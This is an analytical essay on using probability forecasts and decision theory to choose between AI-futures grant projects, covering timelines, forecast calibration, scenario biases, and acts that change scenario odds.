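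A chance that AI arrives early reduces the value of a long project, but often by less than people assume. A book might need five years to be written, published and read widely enough to matter. If there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world before then and makes the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. A project that would otherwise be three times as valuable as the next best option stays ahead until the chance of finishing too late passes two-thirds, provided that early AI doesn't change the other option's value.

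Projects that take several decades lose much more. TsviBT's *FAQ* (2026) defends one such project, reprogenetics, which here means engineering the genes children inherit so that some grow up exceptionally intelligent. TsviBT hopes these people could solve AI alignment problems that no one can solve now. He concedes that the work is almost useless if AGI comes within fifteen years, since the children would still be growing up.

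His defence depends on the later years. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and its arrival is fatal unless the world has first found a way to be safe. Finding that way in year 40 instead of year 50 helps if AGI would have arrived between those years, which has a chance of 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which makes AGI more likely than not within seven years, that chance is still about 1%.

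A one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be an enormous achievement. But by the same formula, bringing safety forward from year 20 to year 10 would cut the risk by about 24 points at the 5% rate, nearly five times the benefit of the later decade, and by about 23 points at the 10% rate, more than twenty times the benefit. The long project is the better use of a grant only if each year gained is that much cheaper.

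TsviBT thinks it might make sense to plan for scenarios that leave enough time for human intelligence amplification. He compares being roughly the 3,000th person working on AI safety with being the third person speeding up amplification. He also thinks that very short timelines leave few ways to avoid disaster, because alignment is too hard to solve in five years, and that a pause in AI development would be wasted if nobody used it to prepare something better. These claims hold only if alignment is as difficult as he believes. He acknowledges that he gives only one side of the argument and leaves out ways that more intelligent people might increase the danger.

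Long research projects have another possible defence, which doesn't depend on long timelines. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that an unfinished line of research can still guide the AI systems that take it over later. The argument concerns subjects such as decision theory, which might take humans decades to make practical. If people have already worked out what the open questions are, they can direct the AI systems to those questions rather than rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

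The argument is plausible, but it changes what the project should produce. A researcher who expects to hand over in three years should write down the problem clearly, show why it matters and find ways to check proposed answers. Completing the theory matters less. Projects that depend on calendar time are different, because a faster AI can't go back and collect measurements that nobody took. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where the data come from following people for years.

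Other readers thought the post proved too little. One guessed that short timelines still cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of about ten, since deep theory takes time away from policy and the safety of existing systems. The same reader warned that a half-finished theory might entrench mistakes, and that people who have devoted their careers to theory have an obvious motive to believe the argument. Readers also disagreed about whether any AI would take up the work. Some thought it would depend on persuading the leaders of AI companies, who would control most of the computing power. Others replied that outside researchers could continue on their own if just one company sold access to its best models. Another reader doubted that anybody should trust those AI systems with alignment research.

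In his comments on Dickens, Faville makes a point about automated researchers that, like the argument about unfinished research, suggests philosophy needn't be worthless on short timelines. He also questions whether an aligned ASI will determine the future if alignment is on track. Somebody could use an ASI that obeys its operator to launch a coup, and the result might not serve humanity or good values. More exotically, an ASI from Earth might meet a more powerful alien one. In that case, what people do on Earth matters in the long run only to the extent that it influences the alien system's decisions.

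How much these objections matter depends on how much they change the numbers. In the earlier illustration of Dickens's three futures, philosophy had an expected value of 4 and work on an aligned ASI's values had 7. If an aligned ASI has only an 80% chance of determining the future, the ASI work falls to 5.6, which is still higher than philosophy. Philosophy scores higher only if that chance is below 57%. If nothing else changes, philosophy would have to be worth more than 5 on short timelines to exceed the ASI work, over half of the 10 it scored on long ones. If both objections apply, and the chance that an aligned ASI determines the future is 80%, philosophy needs to be worth only about 2.7 on short timelines. A reader who accepts the tenfold loss would put it at 1 and keep funding the ASI work.

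## Are the probabilities given to end-states calibrated?

Nobody can tell yet whether these probabilities are calibrated, and it will be decades before anyone can. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and the world will settle into a lasting arrangement after advanced AI at most once. Even that outcome would be weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave a singleton a 33% chance and another gave it 50%. If no singleton forms, that outcome had a 67% chance under the first forecast and a 50% chance under the second, so it favours the first by only 1.34 to 1.

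Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a similar problem. None has resolved, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked. Forecasters with a good record on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but aren't trained forecasters, while "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, are trained forecasters but don't know the subject. Nobody has evidence on how much weight to give each group. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past predictions that had already failed.

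End-states are even harder to score, because people may disagree about whether one has arrived. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that many old forecasts are too vague to judge. Precise forecasts can also become impossible to judge, for example if governments stop collecting the relevant statistics. On the betting site Manifold, traders in *There will be only one superintelligence* have argued about whether a system that far outclasses people in a single domain should count as a superintelligence. One objected that today's AI systems would then qualify unless the rules made many exceptions.

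### How likely is a singleton?

The running example depends mostly on one number, the 30% chance of a singleton. The nearest public forecast is Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), which offers a multipolar world as the alternative and should resolve in 2050. In October 2024, the combined forecast from 54 people was 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. By November 2025, the combined forecast was 33%, from 59 people.

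To use these figures, the funder has to multiply them by the chance that AI transforms the world at all, which is 0.8 in the example. A forecast of 50% then gives a singleton a probability of 0.40, and 33% gives it 0.264. The expected values come out as follows:

| Metaculus forecast | Singleton | Multipolar | No transformation | A: institute | B: charter | C: reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
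| **50%** (October 2024) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| **33%** (November 2025) | 0.264 | 0.536 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

A funder using the forecast would have paid for the charter in 2024 and the bargaining institute a year later. The choice switches when the probability of a singleton is about 0.33, which corresponds to a Metaculus forecast of about 41%. Averaging the two forecasts doesn't settle the choice, because it gives a probability of 0.332, at which the two projects are practically tied.

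New information can justify lowering a forecast from 50% to 33%. But only five forecasters joined between the two forecasts, and a group this small can shift a long way because a few members reconsidered. The site's forecasters also differed from one another in 2024 by far more than the gap between the two headline figures. Their estimates ranged from 17%, at which the institute beats the charter by 4.5 points, to 74%, at which the charter beats the institute by 6.0.

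A funder loses little from a mistake close to the switching point. Each percentage point of error in the probability of a singleton changes the gap between the two projects by 0.23 points, so a funder who uses 0.35 when the right figure is 0.31 picks the wrong project but loses only about half a point. A funder who is wrong by thirty percentage points could lose several times the value of an ordinary grant.

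### The same five worlds at different prices

Aaronson and Barak declined to put probabilities on their five worlds, but forecasters have done so. The Metaculus question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves in 2050. Manifold, where people bet with a play currency called mana, has two markets on the same worlds, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* Both run until 2150. The figures in the table are percentages.

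| Source and date | People | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 230 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 20 | 16.5 |
| Manifold, *Aaronson AI world*, April 2025 | 73 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 43 | 7 |
| Manifold, *Aaronson AI world*, December 2025 | 77 | 10 | 36 | 9 | 38 | 7 |
| Manifold, *AI future*, September 2024 | 44 | 5 | 18 | 31 | 23 | 22 |
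| Manifold, *AI future*, January 2025 | 51 | 20 | 22 | 9 | 33 | 16 |
| Manifold, *AI future*, early 2025 | 55 | 0.7 | 38 | 18 | 34 | 9 |
| Manifold, *AI future*, May 2025 | 69 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 19 | 30 |

In the spring of 2025, two Manifold markets had nearly identical descriptions of AI wiping people out, but traders put the chance at 7% on one and 30% on the other. In an ordinary market, somebody would buy at 7 and sell at 30, which would pull the prices together. Here that person would have to wait until 2150 to be sure of collecting the profit. One trader pointed out the duplicate and noted that the arbitrage would take 120 years.

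Trading volume is very low, even for play-money markets. Traders on *Which AI future will we get?* had exchanged about 5,800 mana by May 2025, and Manifold offers each new user 1,000. On the other market, one commenter had bought 2,000 mana's worth out of a total of about 9,900.

The rules for settling the bets don't help calibration either. Manifold's moderators will settle one market by their own opinion in 2150. The other market's creator plans to use its prices as a guide to the answer, and calls it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". A trader who understands this is partly betting on what other traders will believe, and one trader, when asked what the point of betting was, answered that the price might rise.

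One test that can be run before 2150 is whether the price swings too much. If traders respond correctly to news, the squares of all the price's changes, from its starting value p to the final answer of 0 or 1, should add up on average to p × (1 − p). For AI-Fizzle on *Which AI future will we get?*, p was 0.05 in September 2024, so the expected total was 0.0475. By May 2025 the price had gone from 5% to 20%, then to 0.7%, then to 6%, and the squared changes already came to about 0.063. By this measure, the price had moved more in eight months than it should, on average, over 125 years. An extraordinary run of news could produce the same figure, but a few people trading in a nearly empty market seems a likelier explanation.

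Metaculus's probabilities are steadier. By November 2025, when 245 people had forecast, Futurama was at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%, all within four points of the July figures. Having more forecasters probably makes the probabilities steadier, but the forecasters could all share the same mistake. Metaculus's probability for AI-Dystopia is also still far above Manifold's, which is about 9%. Some of that gap could come from the different end dates, and some from the unclear boundary between Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

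Choosing a different question can also produce a more optimistic or pessimistic number. In January 2025, 387 people on Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* gave a 50% chance of a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human AI. Forecasters on the same site give only about 20% to Singularia, the world of benevolent AI gods. The forecasts may be compatible if good futures with less godlike AI also count as positive transitions. But a planner who took 50% as the probability of Singularia would be assigning it two and a half times the forecast probability.

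### Why vivid futures seem too likely

Thin markets could fill up with traders. Other problems come from the way people judge probabilities, and would remain.

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of "support", roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

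s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. Listing the ways in which A could happen reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, or makes those possibilities more vivid. The parts together then get at least as much support as the whole did, and usually more. This is unpacking. "Death from natural causes" seems less likely than the sum of heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, although the two are the same thing.

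People divide some end-states much more finely than others. Suppose the funder starts from the usual 0.3 for a singleton, 0.5 for a multipolar world and 0.2 for no transformation. A colleague then suggests splitting the singleton into a world democracy, a dictatorship and a single ruling AI. Judging each separately, the funder gives them 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to 0.42. The probabilities of all the end-states now sum to 1.12, so the funder rescales them to sum to 1, which leaves about 0.375 for a singleton. The charter's expected value rises to 5.7, the institute's falls to 4.8, and the funder switches to the charter without having learned anything about the world. If the colleague had split the multipolar world instead, the institute would have gained.

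In another Manifold market, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders choose among some fifteen stories about how AGI might turn out acceptably. The market includes a warning about this bias, which is that Yudkowsky's ability to invent fifteen such stories doesn't make a good outcome any more likely. Traders priced one option, a joke about the bias itself, at 3%, while a serious option, in which many competing AGIs hold one another in check and humanity gets a share, was at 1.3%. This market had 559 traders, far more than either market on the five worlds, so a large number of traders evidently doesn't guarantee that a market is taken seriously.

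Splitting an outcome into conditions can also lower its probability. The charter got a 6% chance of being useful under a singleton because that depended on four conditions, each put at 50%. The 6% is correct if all four conditions are necessary and each 50% assumes that the earlier conditions are met. But founders who seek outside advice are probably also better at finding a charter and carrying it out, so the later probabilities should be raised to reflect this, which people often forget to do.

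Detailed stories cause a related mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which an added detail makes a story seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters for it. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though their scenario also required an invasion.

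"A singleton forms by 2060" may therefore seem less likely than "after a crisis over Taiwan, the United States uses its lead in AI to disarm its rivals, and a singleton forms by 2060". Good scenario writing makes this worse because its purpose is to explain how the world gets to the end-state.

In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists on a country judge the chances of several possible futures, such as Canada holding together or Quebec seceding. They also worked through more detailed scenarios for how each future might come about. Afterwards they gave too many of the futures too much probability. Their figures for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%, which can't be calibrated because at most one of those futures can happen. The effect was strongest among the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually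 forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big theory. Being able to imagine how almost anything could happen is useful in forecasting, but not when the forecaster is given a list of vivid scenarios.

A funder who wants both scenarios and probabilities should therefore take the simple precaution of writing down the probabilities before anyone presents the scenarios, and should closely examine any that rise afterwards. Making the probabilities add up to 100% is necessary but not enough, because rescaling leaves the extra weight with whichever end-state got the most attention, as with the split singleton.

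### When a vote share looks like a probability

Even a careful survey can report a number as a probability when it measures something else. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and other forecasters, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would say then that each scenario best matched what had happened. In November 2025 FRI announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, although the question had asked about shares of the panel.

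Critics objected that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, which are different from probabilities. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panellist who is certain that 70% of colleagues will pick "moderate" would answer 70%, despite being certain that it will come first. The two numbers are the same only for someone who expects the panel to be unanimous and averages over the possible outcomes. A co-author of the survey defended the design, arguing that asking people to predict a later judgement lets a survey reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But FRI accepted the point about its wording, and by early December it had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

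The critics also complained that the slow scenario wasn't slow. It had AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots making coffee and unloading the dishwasher. Respondents had no slower option. The author replied that they only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" covered anything slower too, and mentioned that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That answers the complaint about the missing option, but if some respondents think a scenario describes the present and others think it describes a remarkable advance, the average of their answers doesn't measure anyone's view of the future.

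The format of an answer can affect it even more than the subject of the question. In an earlier FRI survey, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The survey's defenders say this problem is specific to measuring very small probabilities, and they are probably right that a figure like 33% would shift far less. But a shift of only a few percentage points would change the funder's choice.

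### How good are forecasts decades ahead?

The best evidence comes from forecasts about world politics made in 1988 and 1997, when Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

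The study used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise made little difference. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year on border questions as on nuclear ones.

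Calibration in the narrow sense was surprisingly good. The part of the Brier score that measures it was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group, which means the probabilities people gave typically differed from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points. But this result comes mostly from easy cases. About 65% of answers were zero, partly because the scale went up in steps of ten points, and most of the changes being forecast never happened. Nuclear specialists gave a probability above 50% in only 66 of 858 forecasts, and they were wrong in 23% of those. Other forecasters were wrong in 45% of their forecasts above 50%. The end-states that planners care about mostly get probabilities between 10% and 60%, where this study has much less evidence.

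The questions also favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they acknowledge that sceptics can attribute the results to easy questions in a calm period. Specialists scored 0.97 at telling apart the countries that would and wouldn't go nuclear within 25 years, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, concedes that scores that high suggest either that most of the questions were easy or that the forecasters were unusually gifted, and considers a mixture of the two most likely. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country.

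Expertise helped in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes of borders. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests this may be because nuclear weapons are such a technical subject. Whether AGI leads to a singleton or several powers also depends partly on technical matters, such as how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough. But much of it depends on who gives way to whom, which looks more like a change of borders. If so, there isn't much reason to trust an AI specialist's 33% over a well-read outsider's 50%.

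The study also shows how much a forecaster's reputation can depend on one event. Nuclear specialists thought nuclear war was less likely than other people did. Because no such war happened between 1997 and 2022, the specialists scored better, at 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. The arrival of advanced AI could be a similar event, and forecasters who had been right about everything else for thirty years might have the least accurate forecasts of it.

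Even careful forecasts about AI have no such record. In 2022, 169 people took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to Rose Hadshar and FRI, after four months of discussion the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%, about eight times as high. At least one group must be badly calibrated on this question, but the tournament can't show which.

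To get round the long wait for outcomes, FRI scored people's forecasts beyond 2030 on how well they predicted other participants' answers. Superforecasters did better at this, and within both groups the better predictors gave lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. If people who can predict others' opinions can also predict the future, this is a reason to trust the low numbers. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had talked to each other a lot, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range figures read more like opinion polls than forecasts. That seems fair until someone shows that this scoring method identifies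 people who are right about the distant future.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

A planner could reasonably react to all this by refusing to use probabilities. Sarma and colleagues go partway, advising governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as precise estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. This is good advice for a government, which can prepare for several contingencies at once. It helps less when there is money for only one project, because choosing that project implies odds anyway.

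There is also evidence that stating probabilities as numbers helps. *value of precision* took numerical forecasts about world politics and rounded them into the categories that phrases like "likely" or "very unlikely" suggest, including phrases recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and not only for extreme probabilities or events in the near future. So the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information, even though a figure like 37% isn't exact.

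Those forecasts had answers that researchers could check, and they give little reason to assume that people can make equally fine distinctions about a singleton. Combining many people's judgements should help a little. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaged forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's at every time horizon and that averaging helped most at 25 years, presumably because it cancels out random error. Averaging can't cancel an error that everyone makes, such as giving too much weight to the end-state they have heard described most vividly.

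The better argument for writing down a number is that other people can then check whether it affects the decision. "A singleton is a serious possibility" describes both 26% and 40%, so a funder who says only that could support either the institute or the charter, and nobody could show that the choice doesn't follow from the belief. If the funder says 40%, a critic can work out that the charter is the better choice only above 33%, and they can argue about the seven-point gap. Even if they don't settle it, they will know that they disagree about how likely a singleton is, not about how much good a charter would do.

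## Are the scenarios independent of one another and of what we do?

People who plan by end-states sometimes call their scenarios "independent" without saying of what. They might mean that the scenarios are statistically independent of each other, that the questions behind the scenarios are, or that the planner's actions won't change the scenarios' odds.

Scenarios that exclude each other can't be statistically independent. Two events are independent when the probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. In the running example, a singleton has a 30% chance and a multipolar world a 50% chance. If they were independent, there would be a 15% chance of both happening, but they can't both happen. The weighted sum is still valid, because it requires the scenarios to exclude each other.

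It does mean that nobody can revise one probability without changing at least one other. Suppose the funder hears a good argument for expecting a singleton and raises its chance from 30% to 34%. If the four points come from the multipolar world, the charter is worth 5.2 and the institute 5.0, so the funder switches to the charter. If they come from "no transformation", the institute stays just ahead, at 5.32 to 5.26. So the funder has to ask which scenario the argument makes less likely. Evidence that one developer is pulling away from its rivals counts mainly against a multipolar world, while evidence that AI won't stall counts against "no transformation".

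### Questions with linked answers

Many scenario sets combine the answers to two or more questions. CFG's main axes, for example, are how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or several develop it. Multiplying separate probabilities for the two answers gives the correct probability of a combination only if the pace of progress has no bearing on how many actors end up in front.

The speed of take-off probably affects whether a singleton emerges. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks (a fast take-off), a lead of a few months could be decisive in the kind of contest that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a fast take-off is 0.5 and that of a singleton is 0.4. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.2. But if a singleton has a probability of 0.7 given a fast take-off and 0.1 given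 a slow one, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35.

| | Singleton | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast take-off** | 0.35 (multiplying gives 0.20) | 0.15 (multiplying gives 0.30) |
| **Slow take-off** | 0.05 (multiplying gives 0.20) | 0.45 (multiplying gives 0.30) |

The totals for each row and column are the same either way, so a planner who checks only those won't notice the error, but it can still change a decision. For example, a team that could advise a singleton's founders at a few weeks' notice might be worth 20 points if take-off is fast and a singleton forms, and nothing otherwise. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the team an expected value of 4, which is less than an alternative worth 5 points in every scenario, but the correct value is 7, which is more.

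With the same probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on how the answers are linked. People disagree about these links too. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over whether fast gains in AI capabilities would bring equally fast changes to the economy. People who expect a gradual take-off generally think they would, while people who expect a rapid one argue that capabilities could improve quickly without the economy changing as fast. Two planners could therefore assign the same probability to each answer but very different probabilities to the combinations.

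Certain expert opinions about AI tend to go together, but this doesn't show that the events they predict are linked. For example, the "scaling maximalist", one of the archetypes Sarma and colleagues use, thinks that current AI designs need only incremental improvement, that AI will spread rapidly, and that AI-driven research will shorten the take-off. Opinions can also cluster because forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, and so can easily make the same mistakes.

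Checking combinations for consistency, as CFG did, removes pairs of answers that can't both be true. It leaves in pairs that could both be true but are unlikely to be true together. A planner can account for these by asking the second question separately for each answer to the first, such as how likely a singleton is if take-off is fast, and how likely it is if take-off is slow.

### When the choice changes the odds

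The last kind of independence is between the scenarios and the planner's own choice. Savage's theory of rational choice divides a decision into acts, states of the world, and the outcomes they produce together. His formula weights each outcome by the probability of its state and uses the same probabilities for every act, as the funder's table does. Titelbaum explains in the textbook chapter *Decision Theory* that Savage therefore required the states to be independent of the acts.

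Without that requirement, a planner can reach absurd conclusions. Titelbaum borrows the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she shouldn't study, even though studying makes passing likely.

Her argument relies on dominance, the rule that a funder can drop a project, without using probabilities, if another does better in every scenario. The rule compares two projects within the same scenario, so it is safe only if the choice of project doesn't influence which scenario comes about. Minimax regret needs the same assumption because it also compares projects one scenario at a time.

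The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the point with nuclear weapons. His book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out an alternative to Savage's theory. In Titelbaum's version of Jeffrey's example, a nation is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will do the same as it does. The outcomes have these values:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
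| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

Nuclear weapons make war worse, and accidents with them make peace worse too. Disarming is better by 50 in both columns, so dominance favours it. But someone who believes in deterrence thinks the chance of war is 10% if both nations arm and 80% if both disarm. On those beliefs, arming is worth 0.1 × −100 + 0.9 × 0, or −10, and disarming is worth 0.8 × −50 + 0.2 × 50, or −30, so the nation should arm.

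With these values, arming is better only if it cuts the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points, so the example is a weak argument for deterrence. If arming cut the chance from 80% to 40%, disarming would still be better, with an expected value of −30 against −40 for arming. But the example does show that a planner can't choose by comparing columns and has to ask how much each act changes the odds.

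A planner can respond by redescribing the states until the acts no longer affect them, or by keeping the original states and letting their probabilities differ from act to act. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* applies both responses to the student's problem. Jeffrey took the second route, replacing P(s) in Savage's formula with P(s|a), the probability of state s given that the planner does act a. The two formulas agree when acts and states are independent.

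### Signs of an outcome and causes of it

Unfortunately, P(s|a) can differ from P(s) even when the act has no effect on the state. This happens when something else causes both.

Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* discusses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher wanted people to take seriously in the 1950s, that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but Jeffrey's example assumes that the hypothesis is true. In the example, a smoker has a 30% chance of carrying the gene. Carriers have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. Smokers without the gene have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. The probability of cancer is then 9.3% given that the smoker continues and 2.5% given that the smoker quits. Quitting protects nobody on this hypothesis, despite the lower probability, because the risk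 is 20% for carriers and 1% for non-carriers whether or not they quit.

Conditional forecasts about AI could mislead planners in the same way. Sarma and colleagues recommend such forecasts, because the news that an event has a 20% chance is little help in deciding whether some policy would change that chance. They suggest asking how timelines would shift under different investment or diplomatic choices. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe if countries sign a safety treaty and if they don't. A frightening incident would make a treaty more likely, and would also be a sign that AI is dangerous. With invented numbers:

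| | Chance of a treaty | Chance of catastrophe with a treaty | Chance of catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frightening incident (30%)** | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| **No incident (70%)** | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| **Both cases combined** | 25% | 15% | 7% |

The treaty reduces the risk by a third whether or not there is an incident. But the combined forecast of the risk is 15% if countries sign and 7% if they don't, because most treaties are signed after an incident. A government that reads only the bottom row might conclude that signing a treaty doubles the risk.

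Causal decision theory avoids this mistake by counting only what an act brings about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". There are several versions. The philosopher David Lewis's version uses

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the planner cares about depend on what the planner does, and U is the value of doing a if K is true. In the treaty example, this means weighting the first two rows by the chance of an incident, which is the same whether or not countries sign. The risk comes to 7.4% with a treaty and 11.1% without, so the treaty looks as useful as it is.

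Jeffrey's approach is known as evidential decision theory because it treats acts partly as evidence. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, says that Jeffrey wanted to handle dependence between acts and states without using causal concepts. Defenders of the theory have a good reply to examples like the treaty. A government deciding whether to sign already knows whether there has been an incident. Once it takes that into account, signing gives it no further evidence about how dangerous AI is, so evidential decision theory also recommends signing. The decision theorist Joyce, summarising the causal view, agrees that the two approaches often give the same advice, because acts usually indicate outcomes only to the extent that they help cause or prevent them.

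Most planners should therefore write down what prompted a choice and ask forecasters to take those circumstances as given. Forecasters who are told only "if we do this" may guess what sort of world would have led the planner to do it.

The theories still give different answers in some cases, and the best known is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that a person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the person would also take a second box containing $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, at least as originally understood, the person should take one box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Under causal decision theory, the person should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Critics of the causal view point out that people who take one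 box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

Something similar could come up among funders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two isolated people who think so much alike that whatever one chooses, the other will probably choose too. Ten foundations that read the same scenarios and use the same table might be in roughly that position. If one of them funds a bargaining institute, its choice is evidence that the others will too, even without any copying. A foundation following evidential decision theory would consider how ten institutes might change the odds of a multipolar world, while one following causal decision theory would consider only the effect of its own institute. Foundations that can talk to each other can decide together, so they don't have to resolve this.

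### The funder's table with changing odds

The scoring formula used so far leaves out how good each scenario is in itself. If the funder's choice doesn't change the odds, this makes no difference, because the same amount gets added to every project. If the choice does change the odds, the full formula is

EV(a) = Σ P(s|a) × [W(s) + V(a,s)]

where W(s) is the value of the world in scenario s without the project, and V(a,s), as before, is what the project adds. P(s|a) should be the causal kind of probability, with common causes taken into account.

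Suppose the bargaining institute makes a multipolar world slightly more likely, because rival powers that can reach agreements have less reason to fight until only one is left. It moves two percentage points from singleton to multipolar. Suppose also that the funder values a singleton world 40 units above a multipolar one, perhaps because a singleton would have no rivals to go to war with. A unit is still the good done by an ordinary grant. Setting W at 40 for a singleton and 0 for the other scenarios gives a starting value of 12 with no project at all. (The figure for "no transformation" doesn't matter, since its probability stays the same.)

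- A: 0.28 × 40 + 0.52 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.8, which is 4.8 above the starting value
- B: 0.3 × 54 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 16.7, which is 4.7 above it
- C: 0.3 × 44 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 16.9, which is 4.9 above it

The institute's score falls from 5.4 to 4.8, so the funder switches to the reserve. The score rises by 0.2 because the world in which the institute is useful has become more likely, but falls by 0.8 because the world the funder prefers has become less likely. Each percentage point of probability the institute shifts lowers its score by 0.3 overall, so it scores below the reserve once it shifts more than about 1.7 points. A funder who preferred a multipolar world by the same 40 units would instead score the institute at 6.4 and favor it more than before.

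The other projects might also change how likely the scenarios are. If work on a charter made a singleton look more respectable, and this raised its probability by one percentage point, the charter would be worth about 5.2 and would rank first.

Dominance also fails when a project changes the odds of the scenarios. A project that beat the reserve by one point in every scenario would have an expected value of 5.9 if the odds were fixed. If it also shifted three points of probability from singleton to multipolar, its expected value would drop to about 4.7, below the reserve's 4.9.

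The funder could get the same answers by redescribing the states, as Savage and Lewis would prefer. There is a 28% chance of a singleton whatever the funder does, a 50% chance of a multipolar world whatever the funder does, a 20% chance of no transformation, and a 2% chance that a singleton forms unless the funder pays for the institute. In this last state, the institute is worth 10 minus 40, or −30, and its total again comes to 4.8. These states don't depend on the funder's choice, so dominance is safe to use, but they are awkward to write down. With several projects that each change the odds, the list of states quickly becomes longer than the original table.

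### When people read the scenario

Publishing a scenario can also change the odds. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up progress, and pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment.

The main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. The American semiconductor industry made it the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms planned their research to keep up with it. Gordon Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The shared forecast helped firms, investors and governments coordinate.

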